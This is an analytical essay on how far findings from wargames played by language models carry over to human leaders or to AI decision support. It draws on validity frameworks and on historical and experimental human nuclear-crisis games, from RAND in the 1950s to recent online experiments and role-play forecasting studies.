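# Language-model wargames and human wargames: how far findings on escalation carry over

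## Wargames, language-model players and what it takes for a result to carry over

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict or crisis in which players make decisions and face the consequences. The modern form dates from the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game. Most nations' armed forces have since adopted some version of it for training and planning, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

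In the past few years researchers have begun to run wargames without people. They assign the role of a national leader to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and record what it orders. These model-only games are known mainly for how often the models escalate, meaning that they choose moves that raise the intensity or scope of the conflict. Some readers want to learn from such findings how human leaders would behave in a crisis, while others want to know what happens when a military staff asks an AI system for advice. Whether a finding helps either group depends on how the game worked and what the researchers measured.

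Military definitions of a wargame require human players. The US definition, which *Defense Analysis* (2023) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, takes from the Pentagon's planning doctrine, covers representations of conflict in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* adds that if an automated system makes the decisions, the result is simulation-assisted analysis and not a wargame. AI researchers use the word more broadly. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, acknowledge that "simulated wargame" would be more accurate but still use "wargame". Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call model-only wargaming a category error. Using "wargame" for these exercises does little harm as long as they are labelled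 "model-only".

### A crisis game from brief to debrief

Suppose that Arden, a large naval power, has blockaded the only port of Brell, an island state that Corland must defend under a treaty. Arden and Corland both have nuclear weapons. All three countries are invented.

The game opens with a scenario brief that sets out the history of the dispute, the forces on each side, what Corland's intelligence service knows and each team's goals. Players then take the roles of Corland's cabinet in one room and Arden's in another. A control group runs the game, and it may also direct the opposing side when the sponsor wants the players to face a particular problem. But if Arden follows a script, researchers studying escalation cannot use the game to see how two governments provoke each other.

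Each turn, the teams submit their moves. In some games they choose from an action menu, a fixed list with entries such as "escort a convoy" or "fire on the blockading ships"; in others they write orders in their own words. Control may interrupt with an "inject", a prepared piece of news such as a fire aboard a tanker.

Corland has sent an escort, Arden has told its captains to hold their positions, and two ships are closing on each other in the dark. Someone now has to decide what happens, which is called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence lists several methods. In free adjudication, umpires rule from professional judgement and experience. Rigid adjudication uses predetermined rules and data, while the semi-rigid method lets the umpire overrule the rules. Consensual adjudication relies on the collective opinion of players and umpires. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that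 adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, and that they sometimes push a game where they want it to go. An umpire who rules that the collision has drowned forty sailors also strongly influences the next decision.

The teams receive the ruling and the next turn begins. After the last turn, players explain in a debrief what they did and why. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential, particularly for a game that people play only once or twice, where the reasons may matter as much as the moves.

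What anyone can learn from a wargame depends on why the organisers ran it. A teaching game gives the players practice in deciding. An exploratory game has players work through a poorly understood problem to see what comes up. An analytic game, in the narrow sense, puts the same scenario to many groups so that researchers can compare the results. (The handbooks use "analytic" more broadly, for exploratory games too.) If the researchers randomly vary one feature of the scenario, the game is an experiment and the feature is its treatment. As Tecott points out, a teacher who wants officers to leave with a healthier fear of nuclear escalation may design a game quite differently from a scholar who wants to measure something. The number of nuclear launches in the teacher's game would then partly reflect the lesson it was designed to teach.

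Human games are also hard to repeat. GAO's auditors watched a Navy logistics game in May 2022 that took more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security outlet, argues that even a well-funded programme could never run enough human games to separate the effects of players' backgrounds, moods and other variables. Games played by language models are easy to repeat, which is much of their appeal.

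### How a language model becomes a player

A model player is a language model prompted to act as a leader, a state or a team. In Snow Globe, the software that Hogan and Brennen built, the prompt combines a running history of the game with a persona, a short description of the player's identity and goals. It ends with the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" and the model's answer is the player's move. A model also serves as umpire and is told to turn both sides' plans into a narrative of the next month or year. Hogan and Brennen got riots and other events that no leader had ordered just by adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." The software then adds the narrative to the history and starts the next round.

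That history is the player's only memory of the game, so it has no record of anything the researcher leaves out of the prompt. Snow Globe can hide information from players by giving each side a different, incomplete record. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) deliberately made memory fade, so that recent turns weighed heavily and older ones counted for less, except for dramatic betrayals, which did not fade.

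Payne also used a menu instead of free text. Its 30 options form an escalation ladder, an ordered list of actions from concession to all-out nuclear war. He adapted it from a 44-rung ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw verbal descriptions without rung numbers, so they had to judge severity from the wording. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one and disclosed this only to the side whose action it had changed.

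Design choices, such as how players enter their moves, can shift a wargame's results. A player picking at random from a menu of four peaceful options and twenty-six hostile ones will mostly pick hostile ones. Free text avoids that problem, but then a person or another model has to score the answers for escalation. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted them partly by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators had. Results from opposite ends of that range are hard to compare.

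Because a model's output is partly random, researchers run the same game many times. A hundred runs are closer to one leader facing the same crisis a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier ones, than to a hundred different leaders. More runs help researchers estimate more precisely how often that model escalates with that prompt, but they add no information about other models or people.

Models can also take smaller roles in games with human players. War Room (2026) reports that some seminars at the US Army War College used models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes games in which people play alongside or against simulated personas.

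### Internal, construct and external validity

Suppose researchers run the Brell game as an experiment. In a random half of the games, Corland's brief reports that an Ardenite patrol ship has sunk a freighter and killed twelve sailors. The researchers record whether Corland fires on the blockade, and they find that it does so more often in the games where the brief reports the sinking.

Internal validity concerns whether the report of the sinking caused that difference within the study. Random assignment mostly ensures it. With model players, this takes almost no effort, since the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the paragraph reporting the sinking.

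Construct validity concerns whether the researchers have correctly named the cause and the outcome. The paragraph about the freighter reports casualties, but it also makes the brief longer and more vivid, and it may hint that the story is heading for a fight. If the model responded to that hint, the result does not show that casualties make leaders readier to use force. The outcome could be mislabelled too, since a model might fire because that is how thrillers tend to go, which is not what a strategist means by readiness to use force.

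External validity is how far a result holds for other people or systems, treatments, outcomes and settings. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims*, illustrate it with a fictional experiment on jury service. Postcards that threaten penalties raise turnout by 10 percent in one California county, but there is no effect in an identical experiment in the richer county next door, even though the randomisation is faultless in both. They argue that a general causal claim needs all three kinds of validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns psychological research on language models, also treats the kinds as parallel and unranked, so a study can be strong on one and weak on another.

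The line between construct and external validity blurs with AI models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats whether an effect recurs across different recipes for building a model as a question of external validity, and treats the use of a proxy for the real treatment or outcome as a question of construct validity. By that rule, generalizing from one company's model to another's raises a question of external validity, while using a menu choice to represent an order to real ships raises one of construct validity. Political scientists would often call the second a question of external validity too.

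### Four dimensions of external validity

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, do so in the framework that best fits wargames. They split external validity into four dimensions: units (they write "populations"), treatments, outcomes and contexts. The quantity that a researcher would like to know is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}^*}\big[\,Y^*(T^*{=}1,\,c^*) - Y^*(T^*{=}0,\,c^*)\,\big]$$

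Here $Y^*(T^*{=}1, c^*)$ is what a given leader would do in context $c^*$ if the treatment occurred, and $Y^*(T^*{=}0, c^*)$ is what the same leader would do if it did not. The expression averages the difference over the target population $\mathcal{P}^*$. An experiment estimates the same expression without the stars, and the study can differ from the target in any of the starred terms.

A wargame's units are its players, who may be students or retired officers when the target is a sitting cabinet. Researchers often correct for this difference by giving more weight to the participants who most resemble the target. This can work when some participants do resemble it, but it can't make runs of a language model a sample of prime ministers.

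Players in the game read about the sinking in a paragraph of text, whereas leaders in a real crisis would hear of it in a telephone call at night, then see footage of the wreck and the sailors' families on television. The game's result carries over only if both versions of the treatment have the same average effect.

Choosing "fire" from a menu has no real consequences for the player. Even closely related outcomes can differ, such as firing in the first turn and firing at any time before the fifth.

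A study's contexts are the conditions that stay fixed throughout it. If Arden has nuclear weapons in every game, the data contain nothing about a blockade by a non-nuclear state. Varying Arden's arsenal would let researchers measure how much it matters. The game format is also part of the context. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that games bias players toward action in a way that real life does not.

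Political scientists often neglect these questions too. Egami and Hartman found a formal analysis of external validity in only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

### Two targets

An experiment is externally valid only for a particular target, which the researcher has to name. Wargames played only by language models have two plausible targets.

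To apply results from language-model wargames to human leaders in a crisis, a researcher has to generalize from software to people. The most direct evidence on whether the results carry over comes from matched comparisons, in which people and models play the same scenario with the same options.

The other target is an AI system used for decision support, which gives a staff analysis, options or recommendations and leaves the decisions to people. The problem of units is smaller here, because the model that played the game may be the one the staff consults. But an adviser answers a planner's question rather than commanding Corland, perhaps with documents and instructions that the game lacked, and it may be a newer version of the model. Its recommendation is also only an intermediate step, because the outcome that matters is what the staff does after reading it. *Principles and Guidelines for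 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly frames internal validity, for studies of AI assistance, as the question of whether access to the AI caused the difference.

Suppose that a model playing Corland fires in 60 of 100 runs when the brief is in English and in 35 when the same brief is in French. This could be the most important finding in the study for a bilingual alliance staff that consults the same model, because two planners with the same facts might get different advice, but it is useless as evidence about prime ministers. Conversely, if a team of human experts holds fire because a former captain in the room describes what a collision at night is like, that is relevant to how cabinets decide but not to what the model would recommend.

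### Rates, effects and reasoning

Whether a finding carries over also depends on what kind of finding it is. A rate is how often something happens, an effect is how much a treatment changes that rate, and reasoning is the reasons players give for what they did. Here are some invented results for Brell.

| Players | Fire, no sinking reported | Fire, sinking reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
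| Experts | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Model A | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Model B | 27% | 28% | 1 point |

Model A fires far more often than the experts, so its rate would be a very poor forecast of theirs, but the sinking changes both rates by the same amount. Model B's overall rate matches the experts' at 27.5%, but the sinking barely changes how often it fires. A researcher who compared only the averages would pick Model B as the better stand-in for people.

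An increase of fifteen percentage points nearly doubles the experts' rate but raises Model A's by only a quarter, so even "the same effect" can mean different things. If a model already fires in 98% of games, a sinking can raise its rate by at most two points. Egami and Hartman distinguish generalising the size of an effect from generalising only its sign, which requires weaker assumptions. When generalising from models to people, the sign is probably the more realistic goal.

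Hogan and Brennen gave the leaders of two fictional countries either a "dove" persona, which put avoiding war above all else, or a "hawk" persona, which put other national interests first, and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. They warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities but take the runs to show that personalities can affect outcomes. They are right to trust the comparison more than the raw probabilities, but the increase from 1 to 4 could easily be chance. The hawk prompts also told the leaders to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war, so the effect may show little more than that the model follows instructions, which is more useful to staff writing prompts than to researchers studying human hawks.

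A model's reasoning can carry over to human players even when its rate of firing does not. If Model A's rationales mention that insurers will stop covering ships bound for Brell, and experts raise the same point in their debrief, the model has been a useful source of considerations however often it fires. Models and experts can also fire at the same rate for different reasons. Experts may hold fire because they doubt the intelligence, and Model B because its developer trained it to avoid violence. Their rates would then no longer match in any scenario where the intelligence is certain.

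*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes access to the players' private reasoning as a key advantage of experiments with models, though its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders. But a model's written rationale may have little to do with what produced its choice. Payne had his models write down their assessments and forecasts before acting, partly to find out whether the rationales inform the decisions or merely accompany them. Researchers can check some claims more simply. If Model A cites the twelve dead sailors in its rationale for firing, they can rerun the game with a brief in which the ship still sinks but the crew survives. If the model fires just as often, the deaths were probably not its reason for firing.

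## Wargame experiments with experts and officials

People playing the leaders of nuclear-armed states never used nuclear weapons in some wargames, but used them in nearly three-quarters of the games in one large experiment. Whether language models escalate more than people therefore depends on which human rate they are compared with, and that rate depends heavily on who played and what the rules rewarded.

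### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, produced two rival Cold War games. Its mathematicians built the first. Its social scientists, who thought that design ridiculous, built the second and defiantly gave it the same name. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives.

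The mathematicians hoped to test strategies scientifically, so they tried to keep the players' judgement out of the game. Together, the players ran nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, and could look at one another's boards. A table fixed the damage from hydrogen bombs in advance. For example, a country that had not been attacked the year before could lose 50% of its capital, 30% of its people and 30% of its forces in a first strike. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the American and Soviet players began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both their countries.

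The social scientists' game had few fixed rules. They ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and for the last run RAND specialists and three senior American diplomats worked on it almost full time for a month. Teams wrote moves in their own words and sent them secretly to referees, who could leak them to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any run. W. P. Davison, who later took the format to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed that people who had criticised Western leaders for timidity usually became just as cautious once they had to make the decisions.

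Emery argues that realism explains the difference. The social scientists' players felt the seriousness of their decisions, while the mathematicians' players were just adjusting percentages. This is plausible, but the two games also differed in almost every other way. Area specialists and diplomats played the social scientists' game, while the mathematicians' game had only one political scientist among its players. Referees in the social scientists' game could reject a move as infeasible. They also had the non-American teams do what their governments would probably do, and in 1955 that did not include starting a nuclear war. Two of that game's designers sat on the American team. Emery mentions that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously or may have been testing its limits. RAND no longer has a machine that can play the 1954 recordings.

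Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, likened a player to an analogue computer, but people made every decision in both games. RAND later built machine-controlled players. In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, Levin and Builder (1982) describe a system that automated the decision-makers as well as the force calculations, so that the reasons for each action would be explicit and open to debate. Language models lack this transparency. Panda and Reddie call games between language models an opaque version of the algorithmic models that analysts already had.

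### Officials in the archives

The social scientists' format spread to MIT and the State Department, and similar games soon attracted much more senior players. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some not. The players were diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists, some of them in very high office. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) lists McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force as participants in the Sigma games about Vietnam, at least one of which is in Pauly's sample.

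Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games. According to Emery's summary, they did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and they regretted it afterwards. DETEX, one of the games without nuclear use, is more informative than most because its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could. The players still did not see how using them would deter further attack.

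Pauly also searched the records for the reasons that players gave. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, sets out the tally:

| Reason for holding back | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
| Reputation: allies, voters or peers would condemn it | 8 |
| Ethics: it would be wrong | 3 |
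| Precedent: others might follow the example | 1 |

Ludvik admires the study but has two reservations. First, a low rate of nuclear use means little unless one knows how tempting the scenarios were, and Pauly's appendix describes most of them in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood by, nobody would expect a nuclear launch. Second, Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game, for instance, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited action and also worried about escalation, but Pauly coded only deterrence. The order of the first two rows is therefore uncertain, though recoding a few games would not make ethics a common argument.

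Proud Prophet, a Pentagon wargame that began on 13 June 1983, involved several hundred people. Its official report is heavily redacted, so War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* relies mainly on accounts by two participants and a journalist. Caspar Weinberger, the actual secretary of defence, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the final American decisions, while stand-ins concealed their involvement. The strategist Thomas Schelling directed the control team.

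The Soviet team started with a biological attack on Bonn and then invaded West Germany. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. The exchange then escalated to strategic weapons aimed at military targets, which also hit cities. Finally, Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response that NATO doctrine prescribed for that stage, and half a billion people died in the game.

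A single run cannot show how often a game like this escalates. This run was also partly a test of existing war plans, which Weinberger had agreed to try out under pressure, and the American side moved through the stages of NATO doctrine in order, from direct defence to deliberate escalation to general nuclear response. A cabinet that starts with a border riot and no plans faces a different problem. The Soviet players were also Americans, working from what American experts understood of Soviet plans, so their refusal to stop after limited nuclear strikes reflected what Americans thought the Soviets would do.

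Even so, Proud Prophet fits poorly with the theory that realism produces restraint. It was about as realistic as a wargame gets, and the players were emotionally involved. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) reports that the final message in the game was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Involvement seems to make people cautious while they still have a way out, but it may not help much once the fighting has started and they are following a doctrine for what to do next.

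Some more recent games begin at that later point. *Confronting Armageddon*, a study by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2024), examined nuclear use in a war between the United States and China. Players acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use, and the designers deliberately played down political factors. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that three of the 15 runs ended in general nuclear war. The designers were studying what happens militarily when commanders consider nuclear weapons and did not address how likely nuclear use is, so this result does not imply a 20% risk.

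### From random assignment to an effect: *Hacking Nuclear Stability*

The archives can show what officials did and said in a particular game, but they contain no control groups. By 1990, RAND was trying to make crisis games more like experiments. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a game that researchers could run again after changing its key variables. Modern experimental wargames take this further, and Rautenbach notes that their simpler mechanics let researchers run dozens or even hundreds more games than traditional wargames allow.

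Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used this approach to find out whether cyber threats to a country's nuclear command system make nuclear war more likely. There were three competing predictions. A government that fears losing control of its weapons might launch them while it still can. It might instead hold back because it can't be sure they will work. Or a government that can disable its enemy's weapons might become overconfident and make war more likely.

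The researchers recruited 580 people and ran the game online, at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Just over half (56%) were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and 18% were students or at entry level. Only 16% claimed expertise in nuclear matters. The group was far more experienced than the usual student sample, but it does not represent nuclear decision-makers.

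The researchers randomly assigned players to teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of "Our State". They then gave each of the 115 teams two handouts, with the four possible combinations assigned at random. One covered whether the team had a cyber "exploit", a way into the nuclear command system of "Other State". The other covered whether Other State had an exploit against the team's own system. The handouts described the two exploits almost identically, as highly likely to succeed and able to prevent nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically strong, so that if it had no effect in the game, a weaker one would be unlikely to have any.

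In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, teams chose from a list of sixteen actions, wrote a plan and ranked their objectives. Players also filled in surveys on their own. The exercise took about three hours. There was no opposing team and nobody adjudicated the moves, so every team faced the same second scenario whatever it had done in the first.

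**Results.** No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

To estimate the effect of the exploit, one averages over the vulnerability and compares the top two rows with the bottom two. If the groups were about the same size, the effect on nuclear use in the second scenario is

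$$\frac{11\%+21\%}{2}-\frac{0\%+0\%}{2}=16\ \text{percentage points}$$

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had it, the probability of this would be about one in a thousand. Other comparisons in the table provide much weaker evidence. The gap between 21% and 11% is a difference of roughly three teams. The exploit also seems to raise nuclear alerts in the first scenario by about 12 percentage points, but with fewer than 60 teams in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

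The experiment counts against the first prediction. Teams that had only the vulnerability never launched, and 60% of their players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it had made them more restrained. One player doubted whether the country's nuclear deterrent was "real". But some teams with the vulnerability took the alarming step of delegating launch authority to lower commanders or proposing to automate it, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by hacking the centre. One team, which would count as restrained if a researcher recorded only nuclear launches, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system.

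Schneider and colleagues attribute the exploit's effect to overconfidence, which is harder to establish. The handout told players that the exploit would probably work, so it was reasonable for them to believe it. Better evidence is that players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's, although the two handouts were worded almost identically. Some teams also planned to patch a vulnerability that the brief said they did not know how to fix. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

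The estimate is also harder to interpret because some of the teams meant to be without the weapon acted as though they had it. The 16 points measure the effect of telling teams about an exploit, and the effect of believing they have one could be larger.

Teams that avoided nuclear weapons still took aggressive action. In the second scenario, 85% of all teams ordered air attacks, 78% ordered attacks at sea and 81% put nuclear forces on alert. Of the teams with only the exploit, 82% used it against the enemy's nuclear command, as did 92% of those that also had the vulnerability. Many players considered a covert cyber attack less escalatory than an air strike, but the experiment could not test whether they were right because there was no opponent to respond. A one-move game like this can measure a first response cleanly, but it ends too early to show an exchange of attacks like the one in Proud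 Prophet.

### Low-yield weapons on an online board

Earlier experimental wargames, including Erik Lin-Greenberg's on drones, were mostly small and in person. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, instead collected 425 online games with 1,275 players to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as bombs with a low explosive yield, make nuclear war more likely. Supporters argue that these weapons make deterrence more credible, while critics fear that leaders will find them easier to use.

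In their game, SIGNAL, three countries compete on a board of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange does not. Players first signal possible moves with tokens and face-down cards, then decide which cards to play. Over five rounds, they try to build towns and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. A high-yield nuclear card permanently destroys six hexagons, whereas a low-yield card destroys one. In 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons. In 216 treatment games, they also had low-yield weapons and a third type that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

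Reddie and Goldblum estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of nuclear use. With $p$ as the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during a game, and $T$ equal to 1 in treatment games and 0 in control games, their result was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=0.981+0.021\,T$$

These estimates correspond to nuclear use in 72.7% of control games and 73.1% of treatment games, so the tailored weapons made almost no difference on average. But the standard error on the 0.021 is 0.218, about ten times as large as the estimate. The data are compatible with tailored weapons cutting the odds of nuclear use by a third or raising them by more than half, so they don't show that the weapons had no effect.

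Players also knew which round was the last, so they could attack in it without fear of retaliation. Without that round, the rates fall to about 61% in control games and 66% in treatment games. The apparent effect is larger, but still well within the range of chance. In most games, players used nuclear weapons even while the victim had time to retaliate.

The same researchers asked a similar question in a survey. Respondents read about a rival's plan for a military base, a cyber attack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat, and after each they advised their leader what to do. In the survey, tailored weapons did produce a statistically significant increase in nuclear use. Reddie and Goldblum see the difference from the wargame as a reason for care with surveys, which political scientists use far more often than wargames. The options offered may explain part of the difference, since respondents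 in the treatment group had three nuclear options instead of one. In SIGNAL, a player had to spend resources and a token before using any of them.

Both methods gave some support to the idea that people use low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. In SIGNAL, the odds that somebody used a high-yield weapon were about a tenth lower when tailored weapons were available, but this difference too could be due to chance.

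### How far the rates can be compared

| Game | Who played | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND social scientists, 1955–56 | Specialists, later with diplomats | 0 of 4 runs |
| Pauly's archive, 1958–72 | Officials, officers and strategists | 2 of 26 games |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Officials, including the defence secretary | The only run |
| Schneider and colleagues, second scenario | Mixed, just over half senior professionals | 9% of teams |
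| SIGNAL, control games | Convenience sample, university laboratory, paid online workers | 73% of games |

Apart from Proud Prophet, the games seem to show experienced people avoiding nuclear weapons and the public using them, but some of that difference comes from how nuclear use was counted. Schneider and colleagues recorded one decision by one team in each scenario, while a full game of SIGNAL gave two nuclear players five chances each to use nuclear weapons. If each player had a constant 12% chance of using them in any round, at least one would do so in about 73% of games. That 12% is fairly close to the 9% of teams that used nuclear weapons in the cyber experiment's second scenario. The calculation is crude, since the risk surely changed from round to round, but it shows that similar behaviour could easily be reported as 9% in one study and 73% in another.

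The rules also differed. In both SIGNAL and the RAND mathematicians' game, the damage is fixed in advance, and players manage resources and compete for a score. Players often used nuclear weapons in both. In games where players had to write a plan and defend it to colleagues, they rarely used nuclear weapons until a war was well under way. This may be partly because colleagues can overrule a player, whereas a SIGNAL player has no colleagues. One of Schneider's players, who wanted to use the nuclear arsenal, reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

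There is little evidence that separates the effect of the players from the effect of the game's format. The most direct comparison is Pauly's. Ludvik reports that the officials and strategists were much more cautious than undergraduates who played games with a similar format at Stanford University in the 1960s, though officials and students were not randomly assigned to the same games.

Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer educated or expert players. Among individual players, women were less likely to use nuclear weapons first. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues also appeared less likely to do so, though the evidence for this was weaker. National security experience made no clear difference to first use. The player-level results for nuclear use of any kind add little, because the main estimate is identical to the one for whole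 games and the fit statistics suggest that each game's outcome was entered twice. Reddie and Goldblum also cite research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found little quantitative evidence of gaps between elites and the public. Still, people on a paid task website who report national security experience are very different from senior officials such as McGeorge Bundy.

The cyber experiment had students and senior professionals play the same scenario, so it could have shown whether the two groups behaved differently. Schneider and colleagues leave that comparison to future work and report only that nuclear and cyber experts were among those who used the exploit. A later US–China crisis game is a better source on expert behaviour because its human players were 214 national security experts.

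For a comparison with language models, Pauly's officials are the closest to real leaders, but their scenarios varied and nothing was randomised. The cyber experiment has the cleanest experimental treatment and fairly experienced players. SIGNAL has the most players, but they are the least like a cabinet. None of these studies gives a general rate at which humans use nuclear weapons, and their players may not have behaved as they would in a real crisis.

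The two experiments tested different weapons, so the effects they found are compatible. A cyber weapon that can disarm the enemy offers a way to win without retaliation, which a smaller bomb does not, so it would make sense for the cyber weapon to tempt people more. Fear of retaliation was also the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's records. But the cyber experiment's nuclear launches all came from a single scenario with two evenly matched states, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in other scenarios.

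Researchers disagree about why people hold back from using nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues credit a strong "nuclear taboo", a shared sense that using them is out of bounds. One of their teams called firing them "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Ludvik draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Pauly's records, arguing that the officials would have mentioned a moral taboo more often if it had governed them.

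Emery draws a weaker conclusion from the absence of moral arguments. They are also missing from the surviving records of both RAND games, including the one whose players were so reluctant to escalate. He cites Carol Cohn, who spent time among American defence intellectuals in the 1980s and found that anyone who raised humanitarian concerns sounded emotional and inexpert. People in such a setting may recoil from killing millions but explain their decision in terms of deterrence, because that is how professionals talk. Even if a language model gave the same explanations as the officials, the transcripts would not show whether those were the officials' real reasons.

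## How well human wargames predict real decisions

When a language model escalates more than human experts do in the same game, the difference is an error by the model only if the experts acted as real leaders would. If the experts were more cautious than a wartime cabinet, the model could predict real decisions better than they do. Evidence about the human players therefore matters as much as evidence about the models, and there is much less of it than the long history of wargaming would suggest.

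Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, make the main scholarly case for trusting wargames. They argue that wargames have high ecological validity, meaning that people behave in them much as they do in the real world. In Tecott's account, the argument rests on four features: games immerse players more than surveys do, researchers can recruit elites who resemble actual decision-makers, players interact with each other, and players live with the consequences of their own moves. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend wargames for studying rare events and decisions that outsiders can't observe.

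Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen. Tecott doubts that explanation and prediction are so separate, since a researcher who has found the cause of a behaviour should also get better at forecasting it, at least in probabilities. She is right, and anyone who judges models against human games is already relying on those games as predictions. But she also warns that a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues invite others to test their claim. So far, the evidence is mostly about interaction and elite players.

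### Role-play as a forecast of real disputes

In 1999 New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, and executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new companies to predict how the market would behave. The executives ignored the predictions because the results clashed so badly with their own expectations. A manager later admitted that the predictions had been right.

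Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether role-play reliably predicts real decisions. He used six real disputes and a short list of possible decisions for each. The role-players, mostly students, each read one role and then a description of the dispute. The groups met in character and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, and Green counted their decision as the forecast. Other people read the same material and picked the most likely decision using unaided judgement, and 21 game theorists did so using whatever theory they found useful. The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and 27% expected from guessing.

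In one of the six disputes, everyone in the room was on the same side, and there the game theorists did slightly better than the role-players. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped that case and added three new ones. These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the resulting eight:

| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
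|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
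| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages rest on 105 role-plays, 101 forecasts by game theorists and 354 by unaided students. The number of disputes matters more than these totals, and there were only eight, because repeating a role-play of the nurses' dispute adds no evidence about other disputes. Even so, role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight, which would happen only once in $2^8=256$ tries if the two were equally good. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight disputes.

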